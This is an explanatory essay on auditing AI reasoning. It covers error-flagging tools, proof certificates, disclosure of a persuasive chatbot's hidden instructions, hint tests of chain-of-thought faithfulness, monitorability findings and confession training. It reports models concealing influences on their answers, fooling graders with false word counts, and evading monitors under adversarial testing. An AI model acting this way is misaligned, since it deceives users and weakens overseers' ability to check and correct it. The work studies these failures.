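In one example, a model has to work out how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. It gives the launch year as 1992 and subtracts that from 2025. ReasonDiag splits the text into sentences and uses a language model to decide which contain a checkable claim and which earlier sentences each one depends on. It then checks the launch date and the subtraction separately. A web search tests the date, which is wrong (Hubble was launched in 1990). To test the subtraction, a language model translates the step and its premises into formulas, and a program called Z3 checks whether the step follows from the premises. The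 step does follow, so only the premise is wrong.

ReasonDiag's checks are deliberately strict. It flags any fact for which it finds conflicting sources or no sources, and any inference that relies on an unstated assumption. It would probably flag the last step of the van record, though without mentioning a loan, but it would also flag most everyday inferences.

The researchers tested ReasonDiag on 13 chains of thought in which people had checked 1,171 statements by hand. It caught 80% of the errors on average, but only 31% of its flags were right. A simple prompt that asked GPT-5 whether each sentence contained an error caught 66%, and 43% of its flags were right. On these averages, in a text with ten errors, ReasonDiag would flag about 26 sentences and catch eight errors, while the simple prompt would flag about 15 and catch six or seven.

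The researchers argue that a missed error is worse than a false alarm, because a reader can dismiss a false alarm quickly, while finding a missed error may require searching the whole text. This is reasonable if there are few enough flags for a reader to check. In one chain with 154 checkable statements, ReasonDiag found every error, but 95% of its flags were false. Many false alarms come from a single wrong flag near the start, because the tool also marks later steps that depend on the flagged one. A reader can use the diagram to follow the links back to the first flag and dismiss the whole group.

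Following links can also reveal where a model stops marking a claim as uncertain. In one chain of thought about a baseball player's 1977 statistics, DeepSeek-R1 first hedged its figures with phrases such as "I recall" and "but I'm not sure". Later steps repeated the figures as facts, although the model had found no new evidence. A participant noticed this by tracing the answer back through its premises. A record made only from the later steps would have put those figures in the premise field without the hedges.

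Sixteen people used ReasonDiag to examine two faulty chains of thought, and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that they did better than they would have with plain text. Participants found wrong facts easy to diagnose when the tool showed them the evidence. Logical errors took longer to diagnose, because a red mark on a step doesn't show what is wrong with it. One participant said finding the cause still took a "fair amount of reasoning".

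The tool can also check only the text it receives. In March 2026, OpenAI and Google gave users and developers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, so the tool would miss any error that the summary left out.

### "Is 131 prime?"

A reader could avoid much of this work if the system returned evidence that a trusted program could check. In *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, Bowers and Ludäscher propose a framework called TAIR (Trustworthy AI Results), in which AI systems attach such evidence to every answer. The evidence should be much easier to check than to produce, and checking it should not require trusting the model that produced it.

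Their first example is the question "Is 131 prime?". Claude Sonnet 4.5 says yes, after finding that 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 don't divide it, which anyone can check by repeating the five divisions. It can stop at 11 because, if 131 were the product of two smaller numbers, one of them would be no larger than √131, or about 11.4.

The user then asks about 474,397,531. The possible divisors now run up to 21,780, so the model writes a short program to try them all. The answer is again yes, but a sceptical user has to trust the program or run it.

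The next form of evidence is a Pratt certificate, a short list of numbers that proves a number is prime. A certificate for 131 can consist of the number 2, called the witness, and the factorisation 130 = 2 × 5 × 13. The checker makes four calculations:

- 2¹³⁰ divided by 131 leaves a remainder of 1.
- 2⁶⁵ leaves 130. The exponent is 130 ÷ 2.
- 2²⁶ leaves 53. The exponent is 130 ÷ 5.
- 2¹⁰ leaves 107. The exponent is 130 ÷ 13.

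The remainders when powers of 2 are divided by 131 repeat in a cycle. The first calculation shows that the length of the cycle divides 130. The other three rule out every shorter length, because none of them leaves 1. The cycle therefore has 130 different remainders, which must be all the numbers from 1 to 130. Because 131 is odd, it shares no factor greater than 1 with any power of 2, or with the remainder that power leaves. So no number from 2 to 130 divides 131, and it is prime.

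The certificate that 474,397,531 is prime consists of the witness 46,305,020 and the factorisation of 474,397,530 as 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³. To verify it, the checker does five modular exponentiations and confirms that the listed factors are prime, instead of doing thousands of divisions.

A determined sceptic might still doubt the argument about cycles, so Claude then writes a project for Lean, a proof assistant, containing both the certificate and the theory behind it. Lean has a small core program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the definitions and axioms by fixed rules. If it accepts this one, the user no longer has to trust Claude's reasoning, or even follow it. None of the displays tested on people gives that kind of assurance about inferences.

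### A valid proof of another statement

Lean checks a formal statement, but somebody still has to make sure that the statement matches the question. A table in Bowers and Ludäscher's paper accidentally omits the first digit of 474,397,531, giving 74,397,531. The digits of the shorter number add up to 39, so it is divisible by 3 and isn't prime. Someone who asked about the number in the table and received the Lean proof would get the wrong answer even though the proof is valid.

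A reader can find that mismatch by comparing digits. Other mismatches are harder to see, because a formal statement also depends on its definitions. If a project defined "prime" as "odd and greater than 1", Lean would accept a proof that 9 is prime. ReasonDiag has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because a language model translates sentences into the formulas that Z3 checks.

Outside mathematics, a machine may have much less to check. In their second example, Bowers and Ludäscher use a model to map the arguments in a US Supreme Court case, *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer*, about whether a disability campaigner could sue a hotel where she never intended to stay. The model extracts 40 arguments from 164 pages of legal briefs, with 92 links showing which arguments attack or support others. It then writes a program to verify the map.

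The program confirms that every link joins two arguments that exist, which is a check of form. It does not check whether the lawyers made those arguments or whether one really answers another. The program also reports that it has verified "temporal consistency", meaning that no argument replies to a later one, but the printed code never compares dates. Bowers and Ludäscher invite curious readers to inspect the code and decide whether to trust it.

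The model's output also includes a count of 19 arguments for the hotel and 21 for the campaigner, with the suggestion that the case is therefore close. Counting arguments has the same weakness as counting marks in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The example shows what the framework might look like in law, but the paper includes no test with users, and the researchers leave a full implementation for future work.

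The van example falls somewhere between the prime number and the court case in how much a formal proof can check. Lean could easily prove that $30,000 + $2,400 − $12,000 is less than 48 × $450. The proof would be correct, but the firm that relied on it would still pay $4,800 too much because the formal statement doesn't include the loan.

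## Disclosing a stance and showing the other side

A reader who can't check every step of an argument can still ask which side its author is on and what the other side would say. The van record gives this information in its stance disclosure and counter-view fields. Psychologists studied biased advisers and one-sided messages long before chatbots existed, and their research is relevant to both fields, although it wasn't about structured records.

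A system can disclose that it is an AI, that it favours a certain conclusion, or that someone has instructed it to persuade the user. Any of these can be true without the others. The van assistant might favour buying because of its training, with no instruction to do so, or a dealership might tell it to sell vans when it would otherwise have recommended the lease. In both cases, "You are talking to an AI" would be accurate but wouldn't help the firm decide how far to trust the advice.

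European law concentrates on whether people know they are dealing with an AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of chatbots and similar systems to ensure this. A separate regulation requires political advertisements to name their sponsors, but it doesn't cover chatbots. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared the kind of label that Article 50 suggests with a fuller disclosure of what a chatbot is trying to do.

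### A chatbot with instructions to persuade

In late July 2026, 1,500 adults in the UK each talked to a chatbot about one of 60 policies, and rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model. It had instructions to persuade people with facts, studies and expert opinion, without revealing that goal.

The groups differed only in the disclosure they saw. The control group saw an ordinary chat window. A second group first saw a card with the EU's official "AI generated" badge and a statement that their conversation partner was a chatbot, and a banner repeated this during the chat. The third group's card also warned that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. It named the policy the chatbot would argue for, quoted the chatbot's main instructions (including the one to conceal its goal) and described its method. Both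 groups with cards had to wait ten seconds before continuing.

| | No disclosure | AI label | AI label, intent and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in support (0–100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Argued against the chatbot in their heads (1–7) | 3.45 | 3.60 | 4.09 |
| Thought the chatbot tried to manipulate them (1–7) | 2.57 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
| Aware of an attempt to persuade them (1–7) | 4.63 | 4.49 | 5.20 |
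| Disagreed explicitly in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The figures on the seven-point scales are estimates for someone whose initial support was 50.

The labelled group started out slightly less supportive, and people with low initial support tended to move up more. After adjusting for this, the half-point gap between the first two groups was only 0.06 points, so it doesn't show that the label backfired. To test whether the label made no meaningful difference, the researchers had decided in advance that any effect smaller than 3.7 points would be too small to matter. Their data ruled out larger effects in either direction.

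The fuller disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). Only 79% of the third group could recall the disclosure afterwards, so the effect may be larger among those who did. If the card affected only them, it reduced their shift by about 8.6 points. That assumption is doubtful, because the card could have made someone read the chat more warily even if they later forgot it.

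About half the shift remained after people had read the chatbot's instructions. It is hard to say how much of that remainder was persuasion, because the experiment had no control group that didn't talk to the chatbot, which would have shown how far ratings drift when people answer the same questions twice. The remainder could also understate the persuasion, since people who have just read that a chatbot was instructed to change their opinion may be reluctant to report that it succeeded.

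### Why the label added little

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain their results with the persuasion knowledge model, which Friestad and Wright proposed in 1994. People learn over their lives how others try to persuade them, and when they recognise an attempt they begin to resist it. A disclosure triggers this resistance only if it gives them new information. Labelling a television car advert as an advert, for example, would add nothing, because viewers can already see that it is one.

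The AI label also added little information, since 98% of the control group, who saw no label, said they had talked with an AI chatbot. In that group, 29.5% even remembered seeing a label. Among people who did see one, 97.8% remembered it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite two earlier results consistent with theirs. In one, labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In the other, conversations persuaded people about as much whether they believed they were talking to a machine or a person.

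People learned something new from the fuller disclosure, and the table shows that they argued back more and were more aware of the attempt to persuade them. Their anger barely changed. This pattern fits the model but doesn't confirm it, because the researchers measured these reactions after the change in attitude. People might have remembered more counter-arguments because they had stayed unconvinced.

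The average rating for manipulation is a little surprising, because it was below 4, the midpoint of the scale, even after people had read an instruction to conceal the goal. This is possibly because most of the chatbot's claims were true, so people may have felt that it was informing them. An automated check rated 95.7% of its 12,681 factual claims as accurate.

That accuracy also makes it harder to say whether the disclosure helped people. A policy debate has no right answer to compare with their ratings, so a smaller shift could mean that people resisted a one-sided selection of facts or that they ignored good evidence. The experiment shows that disclosing intent makes people more resistant, but not whether it makes them better at telling good arguments from bad ones, which matters more for an audit interface.

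Older research on warnings had similar results. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined experiments in which people learned that someone was about to try to persuade them. Warned people tended to defend their existing views once the message arrived. But before they had heard any argument, a warning tended to move them towards the persuader's position on topics that didn't involve them much. The average participant in the chatbot experiment rated the importance of their policy at about 43 out of 100, so some may have begun to shift when they read the card.

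### Separating a stance from an instruction

The card disclosed the chatbot's position, its method, its instruction to persuade and its instruction to hide this all at once, so the experiment can't show what disclosing any one of them would do alone. Disclosing the position may have contributed the least. The chatbot argued openly for one side, and the survey framed the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so attentive people in every group could work out the chatbot's position. Disclosing the instruction to conceal may have mattered most, since it suggests that the chatbot has something to hide.

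No experiment seems to have isolated the effect of stance disclosure yet. One could give some people a card saying "This assistant favours the policy", others a card saying "A campaign has told this assistant to argue for the policy", and a third group both. It is also unclear whether the layout matters. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used a full-page card with a compulsory pause and a banner that stayed in view, which are much more prominent than one row at the bottom of a table. They didn't test whether readers would respond to the same words in a field or in a paragraph of prose.

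Who writes the disclosure is a bigger problem for structured records. The researchers wrote the card and knew it was true. In most structured records, the model would fill in the stance field itself. This model had instructions not to reveal its goal, so if it had followed them, it would have left the field empty or written something false. Software can avoid this by copying the operator's instructions directly into the field, much as the researchers did, but this wouldn't reveal a preference the model learned in training, since no instruction mentions it.

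Models don't always follow their instructions, either. In five of the 1,500 conversations, the model declined to argue for the policy and offered a neutral comparison instead. Three of those five people had read a card that wrongly said the chatbot would try to change their opinion.

The effect might also be weaker in everyday use. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may get used to such disclosures and stop noticing them. They tested one conversation per person, with one model and one style of persuasion, and chose policies on which an earlier chatbot had been fairly persuasive. But in everyday use, people can also leave as soon as they read the card. The experiment would have missed any protection from this, because participants had to complete at least two rounds of chat.

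### Warnings in writing tools

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a disclosure of leanings without an instruction. In the study, 149 people in India and the United States wrote short texts, on subjects such as a favourite food, with an AI tool that suggested wording. Some first saw a bar chart of the AI's supposed values on matters such as trust and religion. The researchers made the chart by putting 15 questions from an international survey to GPT-4o at least ten times each. People who saw it took, on average, a 20% smaller share of their final text from the AI.

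Participants may have become warier of the AI in general rather than of anything in its suggestions. The researchers found that most suggestions were neutral towards the values shown in the chart. A separate version showed the AI's values beside the participant's own. The researchers had expected this comparison to work better, but only the plain chart led people to write more distinctive texts.

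Other warnings have failed to reduce AI's influence on people's views. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an autocomplete tool that made biased suggestions. Their attitudes moved towards the tool's position, and most of them noticed neither the bias nor its influence. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the second experiment told some people about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but this did not reduce the shift in either group's attitudes.

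It isn't clear why this warning failed when the card about the chatbot worked. The card was very specific, which may have helped. It may also matter that people can argue with a chatbot's claims, whereas a suggestion they accept becomes part of their own text. The autocomplete tool influenced people more than the same suggestions did as static text, which supports this second explanation. This is a concern for features such as Criticality's auto-fix button, because a stance disclosure at the top of the page might do little for someone who has already accepted the model's sentences as their own.

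### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

Disclosure may also change how human advisers behave. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) report in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict of interest can leave the recipient of advice worse off, for two reasons. People discount biased advice less than they should, even when they know about the conflict. Advisers who have disclosed a conflict also tend to exaggerate more. Some do so strategically, because they expect the listener to discount what they say. Others feel morally licensed to push harder because they have been honest about the conflict.

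Suppose a dealer knows that a van will resell for $10,000. Without a disclosure, the dealer says $12,000 and the buyer believes it. With one, the dealer says $14,000, and the buyer sensibly subtracts $1,500 for salesmanship. The buyer now expects $12,500, which is further from the truth than before. In general, disclosure backfires when it increases the exaggeration by more than the discount. (These figures are invented.)

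*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further experiments on both motives for exaggeration. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, by Deck and Tracy, examines markets where advisers have reputations to protect. Advisers told clients about the value of jars of coins and had an incentive to make one jar seem more valuable. Deck and Tracy conclude that compulsory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

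Not every experiment has found these effects. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, note that some researchers think feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce them in real life. They reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. They also argue that even disclosed conflicts remain dangerous in medicine. Cain took part in the original experiments and is defending his own earlier work, but the point about realism is a good one.

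It also applies to the chatbot experiment. The chatbot wasn't lying, but few companies would voluntarily publish a card as blunt as the one Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used. A dealership would probably prefer something like "This assistant is provided by Smith's Vans", because people who saw the blunt card found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recommend making such disclosures binding and open to audit.

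The experiment's design also prevented the chatbot from exaggerating in response to a disclosure, because the server never told it which disclosure a person had seen. In ordinary use, the company that writes the chatbot's instructions knows what users will see and could tell it to argue harder to compensate. A model that can read its own stance disclosure might also change how it argues, although it's unclear whether models do this. Until someone tests it, the 6.8-point reduction is best read as the effect on an audience when the adviser doesn't react to the disclosure.

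### Arguments for and against a claim

A counter-view helps in a different way, by giving readers an argument to weigh against the system's own. To test this, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online participants to each judge whether 20 statements were true. Half the statements were false, and all came from a game in which people write claims based on Wikipedia to fool other players.

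One group saw only the claims. The others also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, an explanation by GPT-3.5, both the passages and the explanation, or a pair of explanations arguing that the claim was true and that it was false. The ordinary explanation reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. This table shows how often people judged correctly, depending on whether that explanation was right:

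| What people saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

When the model's explanation was wrong, people judged 35% of the claims correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. Presenting both sides reduced this over-reliance and raised accuracy to 56%, but it also lowered accuracy from 87% to 73% on claims where the model was right.

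Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the model is right. If it is right in a share *a* of cases, the two displays give equal accuracy when

87*a* + 35(1 − *a*) = 73*a* + 56(1 − *a*)

which gives *a* = 0.6. Above 60%, a single explanation produces more correct judgements overall. With a model that is right 95% of the time, people would be right in about 84% of cases with one explanation and 72% with two. This assumes that people respond to a better model in the same way, which may be wrong. It also counts every mistake equally, although in some decisions a wrongly accepted answer does far more harm than a wrongly rejected one.

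These figures support showing the opposing case selectively. Si and colleagues similarly suggest showing the explanation when it is probably right and the source passages when it is probably wrong. That would require well-calibrated confidence, which many language models lack.

People's comments on their decisions help explain the results. In 42% of cases where they saw explanations both for and against a claim, they went by which side seemed stronger. In Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, analysts are supposed to look for evidence that contradicts each hypothesis, but these readers were comparing the quality of two pieces of writing. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in career wins among baseball managers. The explanation in favour gave his rank as third, the one against gave it as fifth, and both cited Wikipedia. Without the passages, a reader could not tell which was right.

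In another 27% of cases, the two explanations effectively agreed, because GPT-3.5 was bad at defending the wrong side. Sometimes it endorsed a claim it was prompted to refute. Asked to argue against the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons, it objected that Neptune has 14. A failed counter-argument like this is a useful sign that the claim is true, but a newer model might argue the wrong side more skilfully, which would remove that sign.

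The Wikipedia passages did about as well as the paired explanations. People took longer with them than with a single explanation (2.5 minutes per claim instead of one), but the passages came from outside the model. Adding an explanation to the passages didn't clearly improve accuracy, and may have reduced it where the explanation was wrong. With 16 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only fairly large differences.

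The experiment is also an imperfect test of a counter-view field, because such a field sits beside a stated conclusion, and in Si and colleagues' paired display the model gave no overall verdict for people to adopt. Some or all of the drop in over-reliance may have come from removing the verdict. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes methods that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves from methods that help them judge how reliable the system is. The paired explanations belong to the first group, but a counter-view printed under a confident conclusion could easily fail to have the same effect.

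No one seems to have repeated this comparison with a current model. In the most similar later test, Villavicencio and colleagues' diagram of arguments for and against an answer didn't reliably improve accuracy either.

### Objections that an argument raises and answers

A counter-view can also make an argument more persuasive. Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, summarised several of his meta-analyses in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002). He distinguished messages that ignore objections from those that only mention them and those that refute them.

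Across 42 studies, messages that refuted objections were more persuasive than one-sided ones, with an average correlation of 0.08. Across 65 other studies, messages that raised objections without refuting them were less persuasive than one-sided ones, with a correlation of −0.05. These effects are small. If half of all readers agreed with a message, a correlation of 0.08 would mean about 54% agreeing with the version that refutes objections and 46% with the one-sided version. *Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990) found the same ranking of the three message types in an experiment with 17 messages.

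O'Keefe's explanation for the loss is that an unanswered objection gives the audience a reason to disagree. Refuting the objection removes that reason, even for people who had already thought of it. It can also make the speaker seem more credible, at least outside advertising, because it suggests that they have considered the opposing case.

An average can hide this distinction. Across all 107 comparisons in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021), two-sided messages had an average effect of almost exactly zero, because the effects of the two kinds cancel out. The results also varied so widely that a new study of the same kind could plausibly find a correlation anywhere from −0.28 to 0.27. A designer therefore can't count on either kind of counter-view to have its average effect in a particular interface.

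The van record doesn't answer its objection that leasing puts the risk of a poor resale price on the leasing company. A system built to persuade the firm could add, "but prices for four-year-old vans have been steady." This would probably make the advice a little more convincing, whether or not buying was the better choice. The persuasive chatbot had a similar instruction, to anticipate common misconceptions and answer them with facts. A refuted objection in the counter-view field may therefore be part of the attempt to persuade, particularly if the model has chosen an easy one to answer.

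Other fields could have a similar effect. O'Keefe found that messages persuade more when they state their conclusion explicitly (a correlation of 0.10), name their sources (0.07) and spell out their supporting arguments (0.14). In O'Keefe and Hoeken's review of 30 choices about how to write a message, giving more evidence was one of only two that could be expected to help consistently, with an average correlation of 0.23. A structured record does all of these things by design. Findings about speeches and leaflets may not transfer directly to tables written by a language model, but they suggest that readers may find a record convincing because of its form.

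O'Keefe saw this as good news because it means speakers needn't choose between arguing responsibly and arguing effectively. He also describes a finding that the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments widens when people think harder about a message. So a record that gets readers to examine its entries should help good arguments more than bad ones, but readers who only notice that every field is full may be persuaded by either.

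The counter-view could do more to encourage that examination if a separate model wrote it. If that model were told to argue for leasing and not shown the case for buying, nothing in its input would favor an easy objection. The interface could then show any reply to the objection as an inference with its own premises. A reader who saw "prices have been steady" listed as a premise could ask for the source.

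## Whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer

A source can confirm that van prices have been steady, but not that steady prices influenced the advice. To test that, researchers experiment on the model, often by planting a known influence and checking whether it appears in the stated reasoning.

### The hint test

The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask the same question again with a hint, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model's answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful account of the reasoning should mention the hint.

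Suppose a model answers 200 questions, each with a hint that points to a wrong option. On 20 questions it had chosen that option even without the hint, so these can't show any influence and drop out. On 60 of the other 180, the answer moves to the hinted option. The reasoning mentions the hint in 24 of those 60 cases, which gives a rate of 40%. The remaining 120 questions don't count, because the hint didn't work on them. (These numbers are invented.)

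Chance can affect this rate slightly. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises faithfulness tests that treat a single run as definitive, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If 6 of the 60 answers would have moved to the hinted option anyway when the question was asked again, leaving the hint out of the reasoning was correct in those cases. The rate among the other 54 is then 24 ÷ 54, or 44%.

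Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 put biasing features into prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers followed these features, but their stated reasoning didn't mention them. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the test to reasoning models. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning was longer than faithful reasoning, so more detail didn't mean the reasoning was more honest. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

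### Twelve open models

Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models, the newest from early 2026. The models answered 498 questions, from undergraduate subjects to graduate-level science, with six kinds of hint that always pointed to a wrong answer. The five kinds that added text to the question moved the answer to the hinted option in 10,276 of 29,880 runs. Claude Sonnet 4, the main judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of those cases (69.7%). A second procedure searched for telltale keywords and passed unclear cases to three other models.

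| What the hint claimed | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by the second procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
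| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| **All five** | **10,276** | **69.7%** | **82.6%** |

The two judges, a keyword search and Claude, disagree most about the professor hint. The keyword search counts any passage in which the professor "believes" something, whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Reasoning can mention the professor's view and then argue for the same answer on other grounds, without disclosing that the view influenced it. The van record would have the same problem if it listed "the firm's accountant prefers buying" as a premise but every inference used only the costs. A reader would learn the accountant's preference but not that it had determined the answer.

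The lowest figure in the table, 35.5% for the "earlier conversation" hint, is the least secure. The sixth kind of hint added no text and only moved the hinted option to the top of the list, which changed 186 of 5,976 answers. If chance alone changes about that many answers whatever the hint, it would explain over a quarter of the 650 changes after the "earlier conversation" hint, and the rate for the rest would be about 50%. The same correction would hardly affect the rates for hints that changed thousands of answers.

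Scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in Anthropic's test. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the hosted model may have changed and that his judge counted more statements as acknowledgements. A score therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, and it loses much of its meaning if a developer quotes it without describing them.

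The test may also miss influences that help. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models behave similarly, they are least likely to mention an influence in their reasoning when the answer looks good.

Most of these results concern the chain of thought, which readers often don't see. When Young searched for keywords in the chain of thought and the final answer separately, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but the models may have left out the hint simply because the prompt asked them to select one option, not to explain their choice. In either case, a structured record drawn from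 the final answers would usually have left the hint out.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, from tests on small models, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. This is plausible when a decision is close. If the sums left the firm undecided between buying and leasing vans and the accountant's remark settled the choice, a record of the sums describes most of what happened and omits one cause. That is a lesser fault than inventing the sums afterwards, but the firm would still want to know about the remark, particularly if the accountant had a personal interest in the choice.

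### Current models

No comparable score exists for the newest closed models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026 and found that none of them reports a full set of faithfulness tests.

A full set of tests would need more than hints, because reasoning can be unfaithful in several ways. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification, which the hint test can reveal. It may also need the extra text to do its computation, even though the words don't describe that computation. To test for this, researchers alter or remove parts of the reasoning and see whether performance falls as expected. Finally, the choice of words could carry a hidden code. Paraphrasing keeps the meaning but should destroy the code, so if performance drops afterward, the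 model was probably relying on the exact wording.

Developers publish results on monitorability, which is how well someone can detect a model's behaviour by reading its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

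OpenAI stresses that the findings come largely from such adversarial tests. It found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in innocent-looking text, and in its alignment tests Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. So the model seems better behaved, but its reasoning has become a weaker check on its behaviour. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

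Evidence from the other two developers is mixed. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind as finding Gemini 4 Argon's monitorability "more challenging compared to past models", although its chain of thought remains legible and informative. Anthropic's audits still detect unfaithful thinking, but less of it in more powerful models. Astra can also complete many more tasks than earlier models without writing a chain of thought. Better wording can't solve this problem, because a record drawn from the chain of thought then has no source.

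### Confession reports

OpenAI has also tried asking the model for a separate account and training it to be honest there. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that, on request, follows its answer with a report called a confession. The report has three parts:

1. a list of the explicit and implicit instructions, constraints and objectives that the answer should have met
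2. an analysis of whether it met each one
3. any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.

A confession is a structured record of whether the assistant followed its instructions, rather than of its argument. If the firm had told its assistant to use only the figures supplied, a good confession for the van advice would list that instruction, mark it as broken and explain that the assistant had supplied the $12,000 resale price itself.

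In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model puts a word count in brackets after each sentence, which makes the letter look compliant, but the counts are wrong. In the printed translation, one sentence marked "(12)" has 20 words. The confession lists the instruction as not met. According to the confession, the model tried to alternate the counts and failed.

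A separate reward model grades the confession during training. It checks whether the list of objectives is complete, the analysis is accurate and the report covers the uncertainties. This score affects only the confession's reward, not the answer's.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why grading a model's confession separately from its answer should encourage honesty. Suppose that on a hard programming task, a genuine solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training then favours the trick. If denying the trick would also fool the confession's grader half the time, an honest admission gets more reward on average as long as the grader accepts it more than half the time. The grader should be easy to convince, because the model can point to the trick, and checking one admitted fault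 takes less work than searching a whole answer for faults.

To see what the separation contributes, suppose the grader accepts an honest admission 90% of the time, and the answer and the confession are worth one point each:

| After using the trick | Admit it | Deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| An admission cancels the answer's reward | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |

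When the answer and the confession are rewarded separately, the model gets more reward by admitting the trick. If admitting it meant losing the reward for the answer, the model would get more reward by lying, even though the confession's grader is equally good in both rows.

The argument holds only if the grader is more likely to accept an honest admission than a false denial. That seems right for a crude trick such as false word counts. But the grader doesn't have the correct verdict to compare with the confession. If the fault is subtle, "the answer met every objective" may be as hard to check as the answer itself, and if the grader accepted such denials 95% of the time and admissions 90% of the time, denying the fault would earn more reward. More capable models may well produce more of these subtle faults. Developers could also undermine the incentive to confess by using confessions to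 decide which behaviour to train away, because admissions would then be penalised again, though less directly.

### What the confessions caught

OpenAI tested the trained model on datasets designed to provoke bad behaviour, including breaking instructions, exploiting graders and making things up. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

As OpenAI words it, the 4.4% figure is a share of all answers, including those that broke no instructions. If the model misbehaved in 80% of cases, it failed to confess to about one violation in 18, but if it misbehaved in only 10%, it failed to confess to nearly half. The post gives the average without the number of cases in each test, so readers can't tell how much weight each test deserves.

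A separate experiment is more persuasive about the incentive. OpenAI chose a grader that was bad at counting words to score both the answers and the confessions. During training, the model learned to fool the grader with false counts, so the grader became worse at spotting answers that broke the rules. The confessions still became more accurate, and by the end they disclosed nearly all the model's failures. This is evidence that honesty can be the easier way to earn the reward even when the grader is fallible, but it comes from one task, where the model could easily point to what it had done wrong.

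OpenAI found that when the model didn't confess, the cause was almost always confusion rather than deception. The instructions were ambiguous, or the model had not detected its mistake. This is reassuring about the model's honesty but doesn't help a reader much. In the van record, for example, if nobody told the assistant about the loan and its reasoning never covered how the firm would pay, an honest confession would mark every objective as met.

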